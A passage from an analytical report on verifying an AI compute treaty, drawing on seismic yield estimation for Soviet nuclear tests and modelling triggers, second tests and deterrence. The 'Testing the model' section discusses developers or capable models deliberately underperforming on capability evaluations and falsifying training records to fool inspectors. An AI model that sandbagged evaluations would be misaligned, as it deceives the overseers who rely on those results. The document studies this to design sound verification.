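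For large explosions in Nevada, Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give the relation

log10(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × mb − 4.95

The largest Soviet tests had a magnitude of about 5.8 just after 1976, and the maximum rose to 6.2 in the following years. The table shows the yields the formula gives for those two magnitudes after subtracting different bias corrections.

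| Bias correction | Yield at magnitude 5.8 | Yield at magnitude 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 kt | 631 kt |
| 0.2 | 112 kt | 355 kt |
| 0.35 | 73 kt | 230 kt |
| 0.45 | 55 kt | 173 kt |

The US government made no correction until 1977, when it adopted a value of 0.2. According to Evernden and Marsh, it already had evidence that the correct value for Semipalatinsk was at least 0.40. The larger tests appear to exceed the limit by a factor of four with no correction, but by only about 15% with a correction of 0.45.

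Seismologists could check the correction against surface waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and largely avoid the hot rock under Nevada. Evernden and Marsh compared the two methods for 33 Soviet explosions and found that the uncorrected P-wave yields were three to four times the surface-wave yields. The methods agreed after a correction of 0.35 for Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, and 0.45 for Semipalatinsk. A separate calculation from the arrival times of P waves also gave 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

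Evernden had argued for a large correction since the early 1970s, so he was defending his own work. But the Office of Technology Assessment reports that several government-sponsored panels of seismologists had also recommended larger corrections, and that the official value had risen more than once as a result.

### The case for a violation

In March 1987 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests "constitute a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, had already made that case.

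The foundation described the 1977 correction as a political decision. In its account, the Carter White House ordered a new method that roughly halved the estimates after tests appeared to exceed the limit, and Soviet yields nearly doubled within a year. The foundation argued that geology couldn't explain the increase, because waves from the same site pass through the same rock. If the earlier tests had been at the limit of 150 kilotons, the later ones must have been around 300. If the later ones were at the limit, the Soviet Union had spent almost three years testing at less than half the permitted yield, which the foundation said "strains credulity". It counted 15 tests since 1978 that appeared to be well above 150 kilotons, and noted that the Soviet military had new missile warheads to test.

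The point about geology is sound, because an error shared by two explosions cancels out when analysts compare them, and the rise in magnitude was real. The argument is weaker in assuming that a country always tests up to its limit. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, later calculated that the Soviet Union carried out no test above 120 kilotons between July 1973 and June 1979 at Shagan River, the part of the Semipalatinsk site where the disputed tests took place. That period began a year before the two countries signed the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible explanation for the rise, that the Soviet Union had moved its larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya.

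The Heritage Foundation also calculated that the Soviets could be complying only if American estimates were wrong by a factor approaching four. It didn't believe the error could be that large, and thought this was a good reason to reject the treaty. Three years later, the surface-wave comparison found that the uncorrected estimates were three to four times too high, roughly what the foundation had calculated.

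Evernden and Marsh could not clear every test. Even with a correction of 0.45, they estimated five large explosions at between about 155 and 195 kilotons, with an average of 175. They expected seismologists to find an explanation and argued that the Soviet Union would have gained nothing technically by testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150, but an argument about motive can't establish the yields. Statistical studies of the whole set of Soviet tests provided better evidence. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the US government, was home to one of the first groups to do such studies. The studies concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a yield limit consistent with 150 kilotons, while the administration was accusing it of violating the limit.

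### What random error does to honest and dishonest testers

Magnitudes also vary at random from test to test. In the 1980s the US government said its estimates had a factor-of-two uncertainty, meaning that the true yield would be between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time.

With that much scatter, lawful tests near the limit will often appear to exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that, with a bias correction below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had central estimates above 150 kilotons. It also found that the same method put about as many American tests above 150 kilotons. It did not conclude that either country had cheated, because the high readings were within the scatter expected from lawful tests.

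Some lawful tests will appear far over the limit. A test exactly at the 150-kiloton limit has about a 12% chance of giving a reading of 225 kilotons or more. If a country carries out twenty such tests, the chance of at least one reading that high is 92%. A government that treated a reading of 225 kilotons as proof of cheating would probably accuse an honest country.

Random error is also a problem for a country that wants to cheat. In early 1987 the Defense Department told two Senate committees that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this misleading, because it made a very unlikely outcome sound likely. A 300-kiloton test has less than a 1 in 40 chance of giving a reading of 150 or less. The chance that two such tests would both read that low is about 1 in 1,600, and for three it is about 1 in 64,000.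 A cheat wouldn't need a reading that low, since one a little above 150 could be put down to random error. But a 300-kiloton test would still read above 190 about nine times out of ten.

These calculations assume that the error in each test is independent of the others. The agency says that most of the uncertainty about Soviet yields was systematic, because nobody had calibrated the Soviet site. If the error had been the same in every test, the chance that three 300-kiloton tests would all read low would have been nearly the same as for a single test, 1 in 40. The chance that at least one of twenty lawful tests would read 225 kilotons or more would have fallen from 92% to about 12%. The true figures were somewhere in between, so the calculations overstate both how quickly cheating would be exposed and how often an honest country would look guilty.

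### How much error to tolerate

Weapon designers can't predict a yield exactly, so even a country that means to comply may exceed the limit. The two governments agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations about them.

The Office of Technology Assessment compared the test limit with a speed limit. Police don't stop a driver whose radar reading is 58.7 miles per hour in a 55 zone, but they do ticket one above 65. By the same standard, a reading of 160 kilotons would be weak evidence of a violation, while a reading of 180 to 190 would make one likely. A country could exploit this tolerance by occasionally testing slightly over the limit and calling it an accident. The office therefore advised negotiators to choose a limit where a small excess would have no special military value.

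The parties also had to decide how accurate the estimates needed to be, and the American standard became stricter. In 1974 the United States considered a factor of two adequate at a 90% confidence level, equivalent to a factor of about 2.3 at the 95% level that later became usual. By the late 1980s the acceptable factor had fallen to 1.3, although the military importance of a 200- or 300-kiloton test had not changed. Many people suspected that the only reason for the new standard was that it matched the claimed accuracy of CORRTEX, the on-site measuring system the administration wanted to use.

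The choice of confidence level can make one method look much better or worse than another. For a reading of 150 kilotons, these three ranges are almost the same:

| Uncertainty factor | Confidence level | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 95% | 115–195 kt |
| 1.5 | 80% | 116–195 kt |
| 2 | 50% | 118–191 kt |

The Senate declined to approve ratification partly because senators were not confident in the yield estimates. This delayed the treaty's exchange of geological data and calibration results, which would have made the estimates more accurate but could start only after ratification.

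### Calibrating the test sites

To calibrate a test site, a country sets off an explosion of known yield there and seismic stations record its magnitude. The difference between that magnitude and the one expected from the same yield in Nevada gives the bias correction. But it is difficult for other countries to know the yield without trusting the host. The Heritage Foundation objected that the Soviet Union could declare false yields for its calibration tests and so make all its other tests look smaller.

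CORRTEX avoids this problem. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole near the bomb. When the bomb explodes, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens indicates the yield. The method requires foreign staff and equipment at the test site. The Soviet Union had rejected such measurements by 1984 but proposed calibration itself in July 1987. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the offer was evidence of past compliance, since a better correction would also apply to tests already carried out.

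In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a test at the other's site. The official results stayed secret, but Sykes cites a newspaper report that the Americans measured the Soviet test at 115 kilotons and the Soviet team at 122. Both figures agreed with the corrected relation he and his colleagues had been using for Shagan River. This was only one explosion, but it was the first Soviet test whose yield foreign experts had measured on site.

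Sykes then recalculated the yields of Soviet tests at Shagan River up to mid-1988, combining P waves with Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust. His formula for the southwestern part of the site converts a magnitude of 6.2 to about 152 kilotons, compared with 173 under the Nevada formula with a correction of 0.45. He estimated that only five tests since 1976 exceeded 150 kilotons, at 157, 158, 162, 169 and 170. He judged all of them consistent with compliance, but said that seismology still couldn't reliably detect an excess of 10% or less. Sykes had served on the advisory panel for the 1988 congressional report, which used his calculations, so the cable measurements are more independent evidence than his agreement with the report.

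He also found that the bias varied within the Shagan River site. An explosion in the northeast produced a magnitude 0.145 lower than one of the same size in the southwest, which would make it look about a third smaller. One calibration explosion was therefore not enough for the most precise estimates, even at a single site.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new protocols that let each side measure the other's larger tests on site. The treaty entered into force that December, sixteen years after they signed it.

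### The August 1997 event

A later American accusation concerned whether an explosion had happened at all. By 1997 Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. On 16 August that year, seismic stations recorded a small event in the Russian Arctic. Two days later the CIA issued an alert that Russia had probably carried out a nuclear test on Novaya Zemlya (Smith 1997, *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation*, *Washington Post*). The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and the senior American diplomat in Moscow delivered a similar protest. On 27 August the US government said publicly that an event "with explosive characteristics" had occurred near the test range.

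The CIA had the location wrong. The event took place under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the test site. American intelligence and defence officials, outside scientists and the British, Norwegian and French governments told Smith that it was almost certainly an earthquake. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) quotes Sykes as saying on 20 October that verification seismologists in four countries had reached a strong consensus that it was a small earthquake.

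The CIA dropped the allegation on 4 November, eleven weeks after the alert, after a panel of four experts reviewed the evidence. The panel concluded that the event was "almost certainly" not nuclear, but the seismic data couldn't establish whether it was an earthquake or some other explosion. The panel also agreed with the CIA that Russia had carried out weapons-related experiments on Novaya Zemlya in mid-August. The timing may well have made a nuclear test seem more likely at first.

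The panel may have been right to be cautious about the seismic data, but its wording let the government withdraw the charge without accepting the explanation most seismologists preferred. The alert took two days and led to formal protests within about a week, but the correction took nearly three months and left some doubt about what had happened.

### What carries over to compute

A compute inspector could easily repeat the Nevada mistake. Inspectors will usually know the efficiency of their own country's developers best. If they assume that a less efficient rival matches those developers, they will overestimate the capability of its models and flag too many of its lawful runs, much as American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet tests.

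The comparison with American nuclear tests would also be useful under an AI treaty. A government that suspects a rival of cheating should first apply the same trigger to its own developers, whose models it can test. If the trigger flags a similar share of domestic training runs that the government knows are lawful, flags on the rival's runs are weak evidence of cheating.

But the errors are much larger for compute. A factor-of-two uncertainty corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.15 powers of ten, and the factor of 1.3 at a calibrated site corresponds to about 0.06. In the running example, the standard deviation of efficiency is 0.5, so 95% of developers are within a factor of 9.5 of the median. At a calibrated site, a test exactly at the limit would be measured above 187 kilotons, or 1.25 times the limit, only 5% of the time. For compute, a run must reach 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 6.6 times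 the capability line, before the chance that it is lawful falls to 5%. Fewer than one in 7,000 of the example's declared runs are that large, so a declared total alone would almost never support an accusation with the confidence that seismologists could reach.

Seismologists could also combine methods. If two independent methods each have a factor-of-two uncertainty, averaging them reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and averaging three such methods reduces it to 1.5. An inspector who sees only declared compute has no second estimate to average with it.

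Allowing slight breaches would make some sense under a capability limit, because developers can't predict exactly how capable a model will be. But with a spread of 0.5, an inspector couldn't distinguish a model 10% over the limit from one several times over it.

The greatest difference is that an informed violator of an AI treaty can estimate its own efficiency and stay just below the trigger. A country testing a bomb could not predict whether random error would make the next reading high or low, so every illegal test carried a new risk of exposure. A developer's advantage may last from one run to the next. With the 95th-percentile trigger, 5% of developers could commit one violation without reaching it. If efficiency varied independently between runs, the chance that a developer could do so three times in a row would be 1 in 8,000. If its efficiency stayed the same, the chance would still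 be 5%. Models from one company do vary, so the real figure would be somewhere between the two, but repeated violations would be much less likely to expose a developer than a bomb tester.

Calibration is also harder for AI training than for nuclear tests, because a developer's methods may change within months. The rock under a test site stays the same, so one good measurement can improve the estimates for past and future tests there. Inspectors could ask a developer to train a model with a known amount of compute and then test the result, but the developer could deliberately use outdated methods. The inspectors would then underestimate its efficiency and set the trigger too high for its real runs. A calibration run therefore gives only a lower bound on the developer's efficiency.

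## What should follow when a run is flagged

With a 95th-percentile trigger, four out of five flags in the running example are false alarms, so a government that treated every flag as an accusation would usually be wrong. Looking at the declared compute again won't help, because the trigger has already used all the information in it. The inspectorate needs a second test that measures the model or its training more directly, and a procedure that the parties agreed on before any run was flagged.

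### From flag to finding

The procedure should start with cheap, private steps and leave the public one until last.

| Step | What it can reveal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | How far the run is above the trigger | Nobody, since the flag is automatic |
| Request for information | Innocent explanations, such as a specialised model or an outdated method | The inspectorate's technical staff |
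| Second test | Whether the model is over the capability line, within the test's margin of error | The inspectorate, under rules agreed beforehand |
| Consultation | Mistakes in the test and disputes about what it measured | Experts from the parties, in a standing commission |
| Accusation | Nothing new | The parties' governments or a council that represents them |

Early notification leaves more time for the other steps. Erben and colleagues propose that developers covered by the EU's AI Act notify the authorities when they commit resources to pre-training. Inspectors could then ask questions before the model exists, but they can't test it until the developer has saved a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model.

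Suppose a developer declares a run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and the trigger is 1.5 × 10^25. The run reaches the trigger when it is 30% complete, and there is only a 5% chance that the model already exceeds the capability limit. If inspectors test a checkpoint then, and others as training continues, they could prevent many violations. They would have to allow for post-training, which can make the finished model much more capable than the checkpoint.

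The request for information should cover what the compute total leaves out, including whether the developer trained the model on another model's outputs, how much post-training will follow, and what the developer's own tests show. A violator can lie, so the answers shouldn't clear a run by themselves, but they help inspectors decide which runs to test first. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a government has 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to clarify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which they modelled this step, allows up to ten days. They chose a shorter deadline hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. A hasty accusation could do great damage, because their draft lets parties respond to credible evidence of a violation with cyber sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

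Who can order the second test matters as much as which test it is. The draft's strongest tool is a challenge inspection, in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. The inspected country and the country that requested the inspection both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. With a 95th-percentile trigger, 20 inspections would be enough to follow up the flags from about 55 declared runs, if none were needed for anything else. But inspections and findings both require consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites or a finding against itself.

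A treaty could avoid the first of these vetoes by making a flag automatically trigger the second test. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of procedure, and that nuclear inspectors presume such a refusal hides something worse. Refusing a test would also be much easier to prove than crossing the capability line, because the proof doesn't depend on an estimate of efficiency.

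If the test implicates a run, the developer's side should be able to challenge the result in private. Baker and colleagues cite studies of arms control that recommend a permanent commission of experts for this. One, from 1985, says the commission should aim to preserve the agreement by dealing promptly and objectively with ambiguities and technical violations. If the commission can't settle the matter, inspectors can test more of the developer's work or ask to see more of its code. In an emergency, they can demand that the developer switch off its computing clusters while they investigate.

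Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter a country from committing many small violations that add up to a large one. Such penalties make sense when findings are still ambiguous after an investigation, but they would be a bad response to a flag alone, since 80% of them would fall on compliant developers.

### What a second test adds

Suppose the second test catches 90% of the violations it examines and wrongly implicates 5% of the compliant runs, and that its errors are independent of the trigger's. (These rates are invented.) In the running example, the 95th-percentile trigger flags 3,612 of 10,000 declared runs, of which 707 are violations and 2,905 are compliant. The second test then implicates:

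- 0.90 × 707 = 636 violations
- 0.05 × 2,905 = 145 compliant runs

Of these 781 findings, 81% are right, compared with 20% of flags. The two stages together catch 636 of the 786 violations (81%), down from the 90% that the trigger flagged. The share of compliant runs wrongly implicated falls from 32% to 1.6%. If the parties declare ten compliant runs a year, they should expect about one wrongful finding every six years, instead of three false alarms a year.

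| Quantile | Runs to check | Violations caught | Compliant runs implicated | Findings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 2% | 17% | 0.04% | 97% |
| 80th | 12% | 52% | 0.4% | 91% |
| 95th | 36% | 81% | 1.6% | 81% |
| 99th | 63% | 89% | 3.0% | 72% |

A low trigger is easier to defend when flagged runs get a second test, because most false alarms then lead only to a check. But someone has to carry out those checks, and moving from the 95th to the 99th percentile raises the share of declared runs that need one from 36% to 63%. Each extra violation caught comes with about two more wrongful findings and more than 40 more checks.

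The chance that a positive result is correct also depends on the run's compute. A positive result multiplies the odds of a violation by 90 ÷ 5, or 18. A run exactly at the 95th-percentile trigger starts with a 5% chance of being a violation, and a positive result raises that to just under 50%. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, the chance rises from 50% to 95%. A positive result just above the trigger is therefore a reason to test again, but much too weak to support an accusation. If two independent tests of this quality had to implicate a run, 99% of findings would be right, but the share of violations caught would fall from 81% to 73%.

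Real tests are unlikely to be fully independent of the trigger. The trigger flags large runs, which tend to be closer to the capability line, where any test of capability makes more mistakes. In the running example, about 21% of flagged compliant runs are within a factor of two of the line, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. Suppose the second test wrongly finds a violation in 20% of compliant runs that close to the line and 3.5% of the rest. Its error rate across all compliant runs is still 5%, but among flagged ones it is 7%, and the share of violation findings that are correct falls from 81% to 76%. Inspectors should therefore measure a test's error rate on models like those they expect to flag.

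### Testing the model

A capability evaluation scores the model on tasks, so it comes closest to measuring what the treaty limits. The parties would first have to translate the capability line into test scores, for example by training smaller models with the reference method and extrapolating. An error in that translation would skew every developer's results in the same direction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three conditions for an evaluation that rivals could trust. The inspectors must have the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the evaluation must measure what it is supposed to.

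A secure area of a chip can meet the first condition by computing a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the model and the code that runs it. If the fingerprint from the test matches the one from the end of training, the model is the same. Scher and Thiergart considered this solved in principle in 2024 but thought a usable system was one to four years away, partly because nobody had thoroughly tested AI chips against attacks by a well-funded state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still lists this kind of secure hardware among the mechanisms that need research and development before a treaty could rely on them.

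The third condition will probably be harder to meet. A developer can train a model to perform badly in tests, and a sufficiently capable model might do so without being told to. Even with an honest developer, inspectors may fail to find the prompts or tools that bring out the model's full ability. They can get closer to seeing it by fine-tuning the model themselves or by examining its internal workings, but both require much more access than sending it questions. Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to reliably prove that a sufficiently advanced system has shown its full ability.

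Underperformance could make the second stage much less useful. If it reduced the share of flagged violations that the test catches from 90% to 30%, the two stages together would catch only 27% of all violations. A pass would also be weaker evidence of compliance. The chance that a flagged run that passes is a violation would rise from 2.5% to 15%, not far below the 20% chance before the test.

Inspectors can look for signs outside the test that a model is more capable than it appeared. If the developer sells access to the model, inspectors can repeat the evaluation on the public version and compare the scores. Governments could also watch for automation or economic effects that a weak model couldn't produce. Scher and Thiergart warn that two important uses, cyber operations and AI research, may leave few visible traces.

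Capability evaluations are ready to use where developers cooperate. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests models before release, by agreement with the companies. A company that volunteers for testing has less reason to cheat than a state that has secretly broken a treaty, so experience with voluntary tests is weak evidence of how often inspectors would miss a violation.

### Checking how the developer trained the model

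A review of training records addresses the uncertainty that caused the flag. A developer could hand over records today that show which architecture and data it used, whether it distilled the model from a larger one, and how much post-training it did. Inspectors can then estimate the developer's efficiency from its methods instead of from a general range.

Such an estimate can repeat the trigger's errors. If inspectors overestimated the field's yearly progress when they set the trigger, and use the same figure to interpret the records, they will overestimate the developer's efficiency both times. In the extreme case, the second test would always agree with the first, and 80% of findings would still be wrong. Inspectors should therefore use the records to correct their estimate for this developer, where possible using different evidence from the trigger.

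The developer may also falsify its records, which inspectors can guard against by rerunning parts of the training. During training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and records which data it used between saves. Inspectors then pick a few segments, repeat the training from the weights saved at the start of each, and check that they arrive at the weights saved at the end. Ansari considers these proofs of training technically plausible but says they lack working prototypes. Baker and colleagues say that detecting code and data designed to fool a partial rerun is an open problem.

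Inspectors can also rerun the developer's own evaluations, but computers often give slightly different answers when they repeat the same work. Some models choose words partly at random, for instance, and rounding errors depend on the order in which chips add numbers. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to repeating a model's answers exactly and think engineers can remove them all fairly simply, for example by recording the random numbers and using whole-number arithmetic.

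A rerun shows that the developer did what it declared, but it doesn't show how capable the model is. If the developer trained the model to underperform, rerunning its evaluation will reproduce the misleading score. Reruns are useful because they make other evidence more trustworthy. For example, once inspectors have confirmed the training records, they can train a small model with the recorded method and compare its efficiency with that of the reference method. The developer then couldn't mislead them by demonstrating an outdated method. The comparison might still underestimate the recorded method's efficiency, because some methods help more at larger scales.

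### Arranging access

Each of these tests needs a place to run and someone both sides trust to run it. Managed access lets inspectors answer an agreed question while limiting what else they can see. In the simplest version, inspectors visit the developer, watch its staff run the evaluation on its own machines, and leave without copying anything. Ansari rates on-site inspection as deployable now, although it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring. The highest level of auditing in his survey also includes short-notice visits, destructive tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who defined that level say it is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

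Confidential computing, a security feature of recent AI chips, lets inspectors run their test on the developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says the feature already makes some verification possible but is unlikely to be secure against every state. The parties could instead build and guard a neutral data centre together. That would also give them a place for reruns, but Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

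Experts disagree on how soon better hardware could help. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that optimistic experts expect verification hardware for use between states to take two years and cost tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible. A treaty that started soon would therefore have to rely on visits, records and interviews.

Interviewing the developer's engineers requires no new technology. Interviews may also be less likely than a technical review to share the trigger's errors, because their errors arise when engineers lie or don't know the answer rather than from assumptions about training efficiency. Baker and colleagues consider interviews relatively simple but of unclear effectiveness, since a violator's staff may lie without getting caught. To include interviews in the calculation above, the parties would first have to estimate how often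 interviewers accuse honest engineers.

### Two designs with a second stage

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a monitored threshold and a strict threshold a hundred times higher. A developer whose run falls between the two must hand over its training code and data and get American and Chinese approval before starting. The agreement's technical body can then test the model and pause the run.

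A test can't clear a run above the strict threshold, so the second stage protects developers only in the middle band. That stage begins before training, so a run in the band is more like a licence application than a suspected violation. This avoids most of the stigma of a flag, but every developer in the band must go through the full check, however harmless its model. The draft also uses the test results to decide whether its thresholds need changing, a step that a procedure aimed only at catching violators might not include.

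The two thresholds leave a wide margin for uncertainty about efficiency. An unmonitored developer would have to be a hundred times as efficient as the reference method to match what that method achieves at the strict threshold. In the running example, the chance of that is 0.003% with a bell curve and about 1% with fat tails. An agreement that limited capability could use the same structure, with a low first threshold that leads to testing, but the test result would need to replace the strict threshold. Otherwise, a very inefficient developer could still break the rules with a harmless model.

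The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on the developer, which must supply the evidence if it wants to rebut the presumption that its model is high-impact. Erben and colleagues list the duties that come with the presumption, such as evaluating the model, keeping it secure and reporting serious incidents.

Requiring the developer to rebut a presumption suits a regulator, because the developer knows its model best and the duties are useful even if the model turns out to be harmless. Under a treaty, a developer that offered no evidence could be treated as a violator. Suppose half of the compliant developers flagged at the 95th percentile didn't rebut the presumption, because the evidence would expose their methods or because they didn't have it, and the other half took the second test described above. About 17% of all compliant runs would then count as violations, compared with 1.6% if inspectors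 tested every flagged run themselves.

A treaty could still borrow from both designs. It could presume that a flagged run needs testing, as the EU presumes that a large model needs oversight, and require the developer to give inspectors access. The inspectorate would then have to show that the model exceeded the capability limit before any government could call the run a violation.

### Secrets and delays

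More checks expose sensitive work to more people. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this a "transparency-security tradeoff" and says it is worst where basic facts, such as the location of a data centre, could give away strategic information. A compute treaty needs the second test because inspectors don't know how efficiently a developer trains, but the developer's methods may be its most valuable secret. If an inspection leaked a better method, other developers could build more capable models with the same compute, and some could cross the capability line without reaching the trigger.

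How much information a test leaks depends mostly on its output. Baker and colleagues describe a range from a single yes or no, through kilobytes that might reveal an algorithm or a little training data, to the terabytes in a large model's weights or a full dataset. Even a yes or no reveals something. If a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP passes a test with the capability line at 10^26, everyone who knows the result learns that the developer's efficiency is probably below 5. That disclosure seems acceptable in exchange for clearing the developer.

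The training data that inspectors need for a rerun may include medical records or classified material. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer keep such data encrypted in its own country, store only a random sample, or delete it within days if inspectors find no discrepancies. Shorter storage protects privacy but leaves less time to resolve a dispute, so the parties would need to set a storage period that matches the length of the dispute procedure.

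The draft agreement shows how hard it is to keep secrets from the countries that most want them. Scher and colleagues would supervise access, require a log of who looks at the data, forbid inspectors to take storage devices away, and deny parties access to models they didn't train. But the technical body must pass all the information it receives or generates about compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Chinese company might reasonably fear that this includes its training code. If a treaty's second test produces a yes or no, the parties should receive only that answer, and more only if the result goes to consultation.

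Delay is easier to reduce. If developers had to stop every flagged run, a 95th-percentile trigger would halt 36 of every 100 declared runs, 29 of them compliant. If they could continue while inspectors tested a checkpoint, and had to stop only after a positive result, about 8 runs would halt, only one or two of them compliant. The model could cross the line during the test, but inspectors can limit this risk by testing as soon as the run reaches the trigger, when a crossing is still unlikely, and by capping how much more compute the developer may use before the test is finished.

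Inspectors can reduce the burden further by asking questions before testing. If the request for information alone cleared half of the compliant flagged runs without clearing any violations, inspectors would have to test 22 of every 100 declared runs instead of 36. In practice, the answers wouldn't separate compliant runs from violations so reliably. Developers change their methods during training, and under the draft agreement they may make only small changes that the technical body has approved in advance. A rule that strict could slow lawful research more than the test would.

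The objection is therefore strongest against routine access to code and data for every large run. It is weaker against a short capability test with a yes-or-no result. Refusing such a test also harms honest developers, because they remain under suspicion if nobody investigates the flag.

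## How both errors affect trust in the agreement

Every year, a government that has signed a treaty decides whether to stay in it and whether to obey it. False alarms make the treaty less valuable to countries that comply, and missed violations make cheating less risky. A simple repeated game can include these effects, which are left out when the two errors are weighed for one training run at a time.

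### A repeated game

Suppose a country trains one model a year and gets a benefit of 1 from each year of cooperation. It values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's. The trigger flags a compliant run with probability a and a violation with probability d. A flag ends the treaty permanently, and the country gets no benefit from it afterward.

Let V be the total value of complying. The country gets 1 this year, and the treaty survives into next year with probability 1 − a, so V = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − a) × V. Solving for V gives

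V = 1 / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − a))

Now suppose the country cheats once, for an extra gain of g. The treaty then survives with probability 1 − d instead of 1 − a, which costs the country 0.9 × (d − a) × V in future benefits. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

g ≤ 0.9 × (d − a) / (1 − 0.9 × (1 − a))

A perfect inspector (a = 0, d = 1) could deter any gain up to 9, meaning nine years' worth of cooperation. The table applies the formula to the running example. In the last row, only a positive result on the second test ends the treaty.

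| Trigger | a | d | Average life of the treaty if the country complies | Value of complying | Largest gain deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 0.9% | 18% | 111 years | 9.3 | 1.5 |
| 80th | 8% | 58% | 12 years | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| 95th | 32% | 90% | 3 years | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 99th | 60% | 99% | 1.7 years | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 95th, then a second test | 1.6% | 81% | 64 years | 8.8 | 6.3 |

The 95th-percentile trigger catches five times as many violations as the central one, but the largest gain from cheating that it can deter is slightly smaller. With the 95th-percentile trigger, even an honest country expects a false alarm to end the treaty within about three years, so it has little to lose by cheating. It has much more to lose under the central trigger, but its cheating would probably go undetected. The best trigger in this game is at about the 77th percentile, which deters cheating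 for gains of up to 2.6.

The second test changes which trigger is best. If a flag leads only to a test, the limit is 1.5 with the trigger at the 50th percentile, 4.5 at the 80th, 6.3 at the 95th and 6.1 at the 99th. A cautious trigger therefore weakens deterrence when a flag ends the treaty but strengthens it when a flag leads to a good test.

False alarms remain a problem even if the country cares a great deal about the future. As the discount factor approaches 1, the limit approaches (d − a) / a, which is only 1.9 at the 95th percentile but about 50 with the second test.

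A forbidden model could be worth far more to a country than two or three years of cooperation. If a government believes one such model would give it a permanent lead over its rivals, even the perfect inspector's limit of 9 may be too low, in which case no choice of quantile will help.

### What the game leaves out

The game assumes one run a year. Suppose instead that the parties train ten models a year between them, that a flag on any of them ends the treaty, and that the errors are independent. The largest gain a country must forgo from one violation then falls to 0.8 at the 50th percentile, 0.3 at the 80th and 0.02 at the 95th. With the second test after a 95th-percentile trigger, it is still 2.7. A treaty that covers many runs therefore can't rely on flags alone unless the trigger is so high that it misses most violations.

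The game also assumes that violators don't choose the size of their runs to avoid the trigger. For the 5% of developers who can cross the capability line below a 95th-percentile trigger, d is zero, so the threat of a flag does not deter them.

The most extreme assumption is that one flag ends the treaty forever. If a flag at the 95th percentile instead suspends it for three years, the value of complying rises from 2.6 to 5.7, and the largest gain from cheating that the treaty deters falls from 1.4 to 0.8. If the actual gain from cheating is no greater than 0.8, the shorter penalty is better for everyone. But countries could train whatever they liked during the suspension, and three years is long enough in AI that they might all have crossed the treaty's capability line by the time it resumed.

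### Cartels, audits and repeated tests

Economists studied the same problem in cartels. Firms that agree to restrict output can't see one another's production, only the market price, and a low price may mean that a firm is cheating or just that demand is weak. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) showed that such a cartel could in principle still enforce its agreement if the firms stopped cooperating for a while whenever the price fell below a set level.

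In the repeated game above, if the threatened penalty deters all cheating, every flag is a false alarm. The parties still have to impose the penalty, because cheating would become safe if they excused flags on the grounds that they knew everyone was complying. This makes the arrangement hard to defend in public, since each government would be punishing a partner it believed innocent.

*Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981) works out the best trigger and length of punishment for a cartel. As demand becomes less predictable or more firms join, the best output the firms can sustain rises or stays the same, and higher output means less restraint. As more firms join, output also approaches the level they would choose without a cartel. If treaties work similarly, parties with a noisy measure of capability may have to accept a weaker limit, and an agreement between two countries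 will be easier to sustain than one among twenty. But firms in a cartel care only about profit, while governments may also fear what their own models could do.

Audits of individuals raise a similar question about how severe the penalty should be. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models lenders and admissions offices that check applicants' claims and sometimes accuse honest ones. More auditing improves overall welfare until it is just enough to deter faking, then reduces it. Applicants respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the severity of the penalty, so rare audits with harsh penalties can deter as well as frequent audits with mild ones. A lender that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers harsh penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm prefers mild penalties and frequent audits. A government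 judging a rival's developers also bears little of that harm, so it may favour harsh penalties too.

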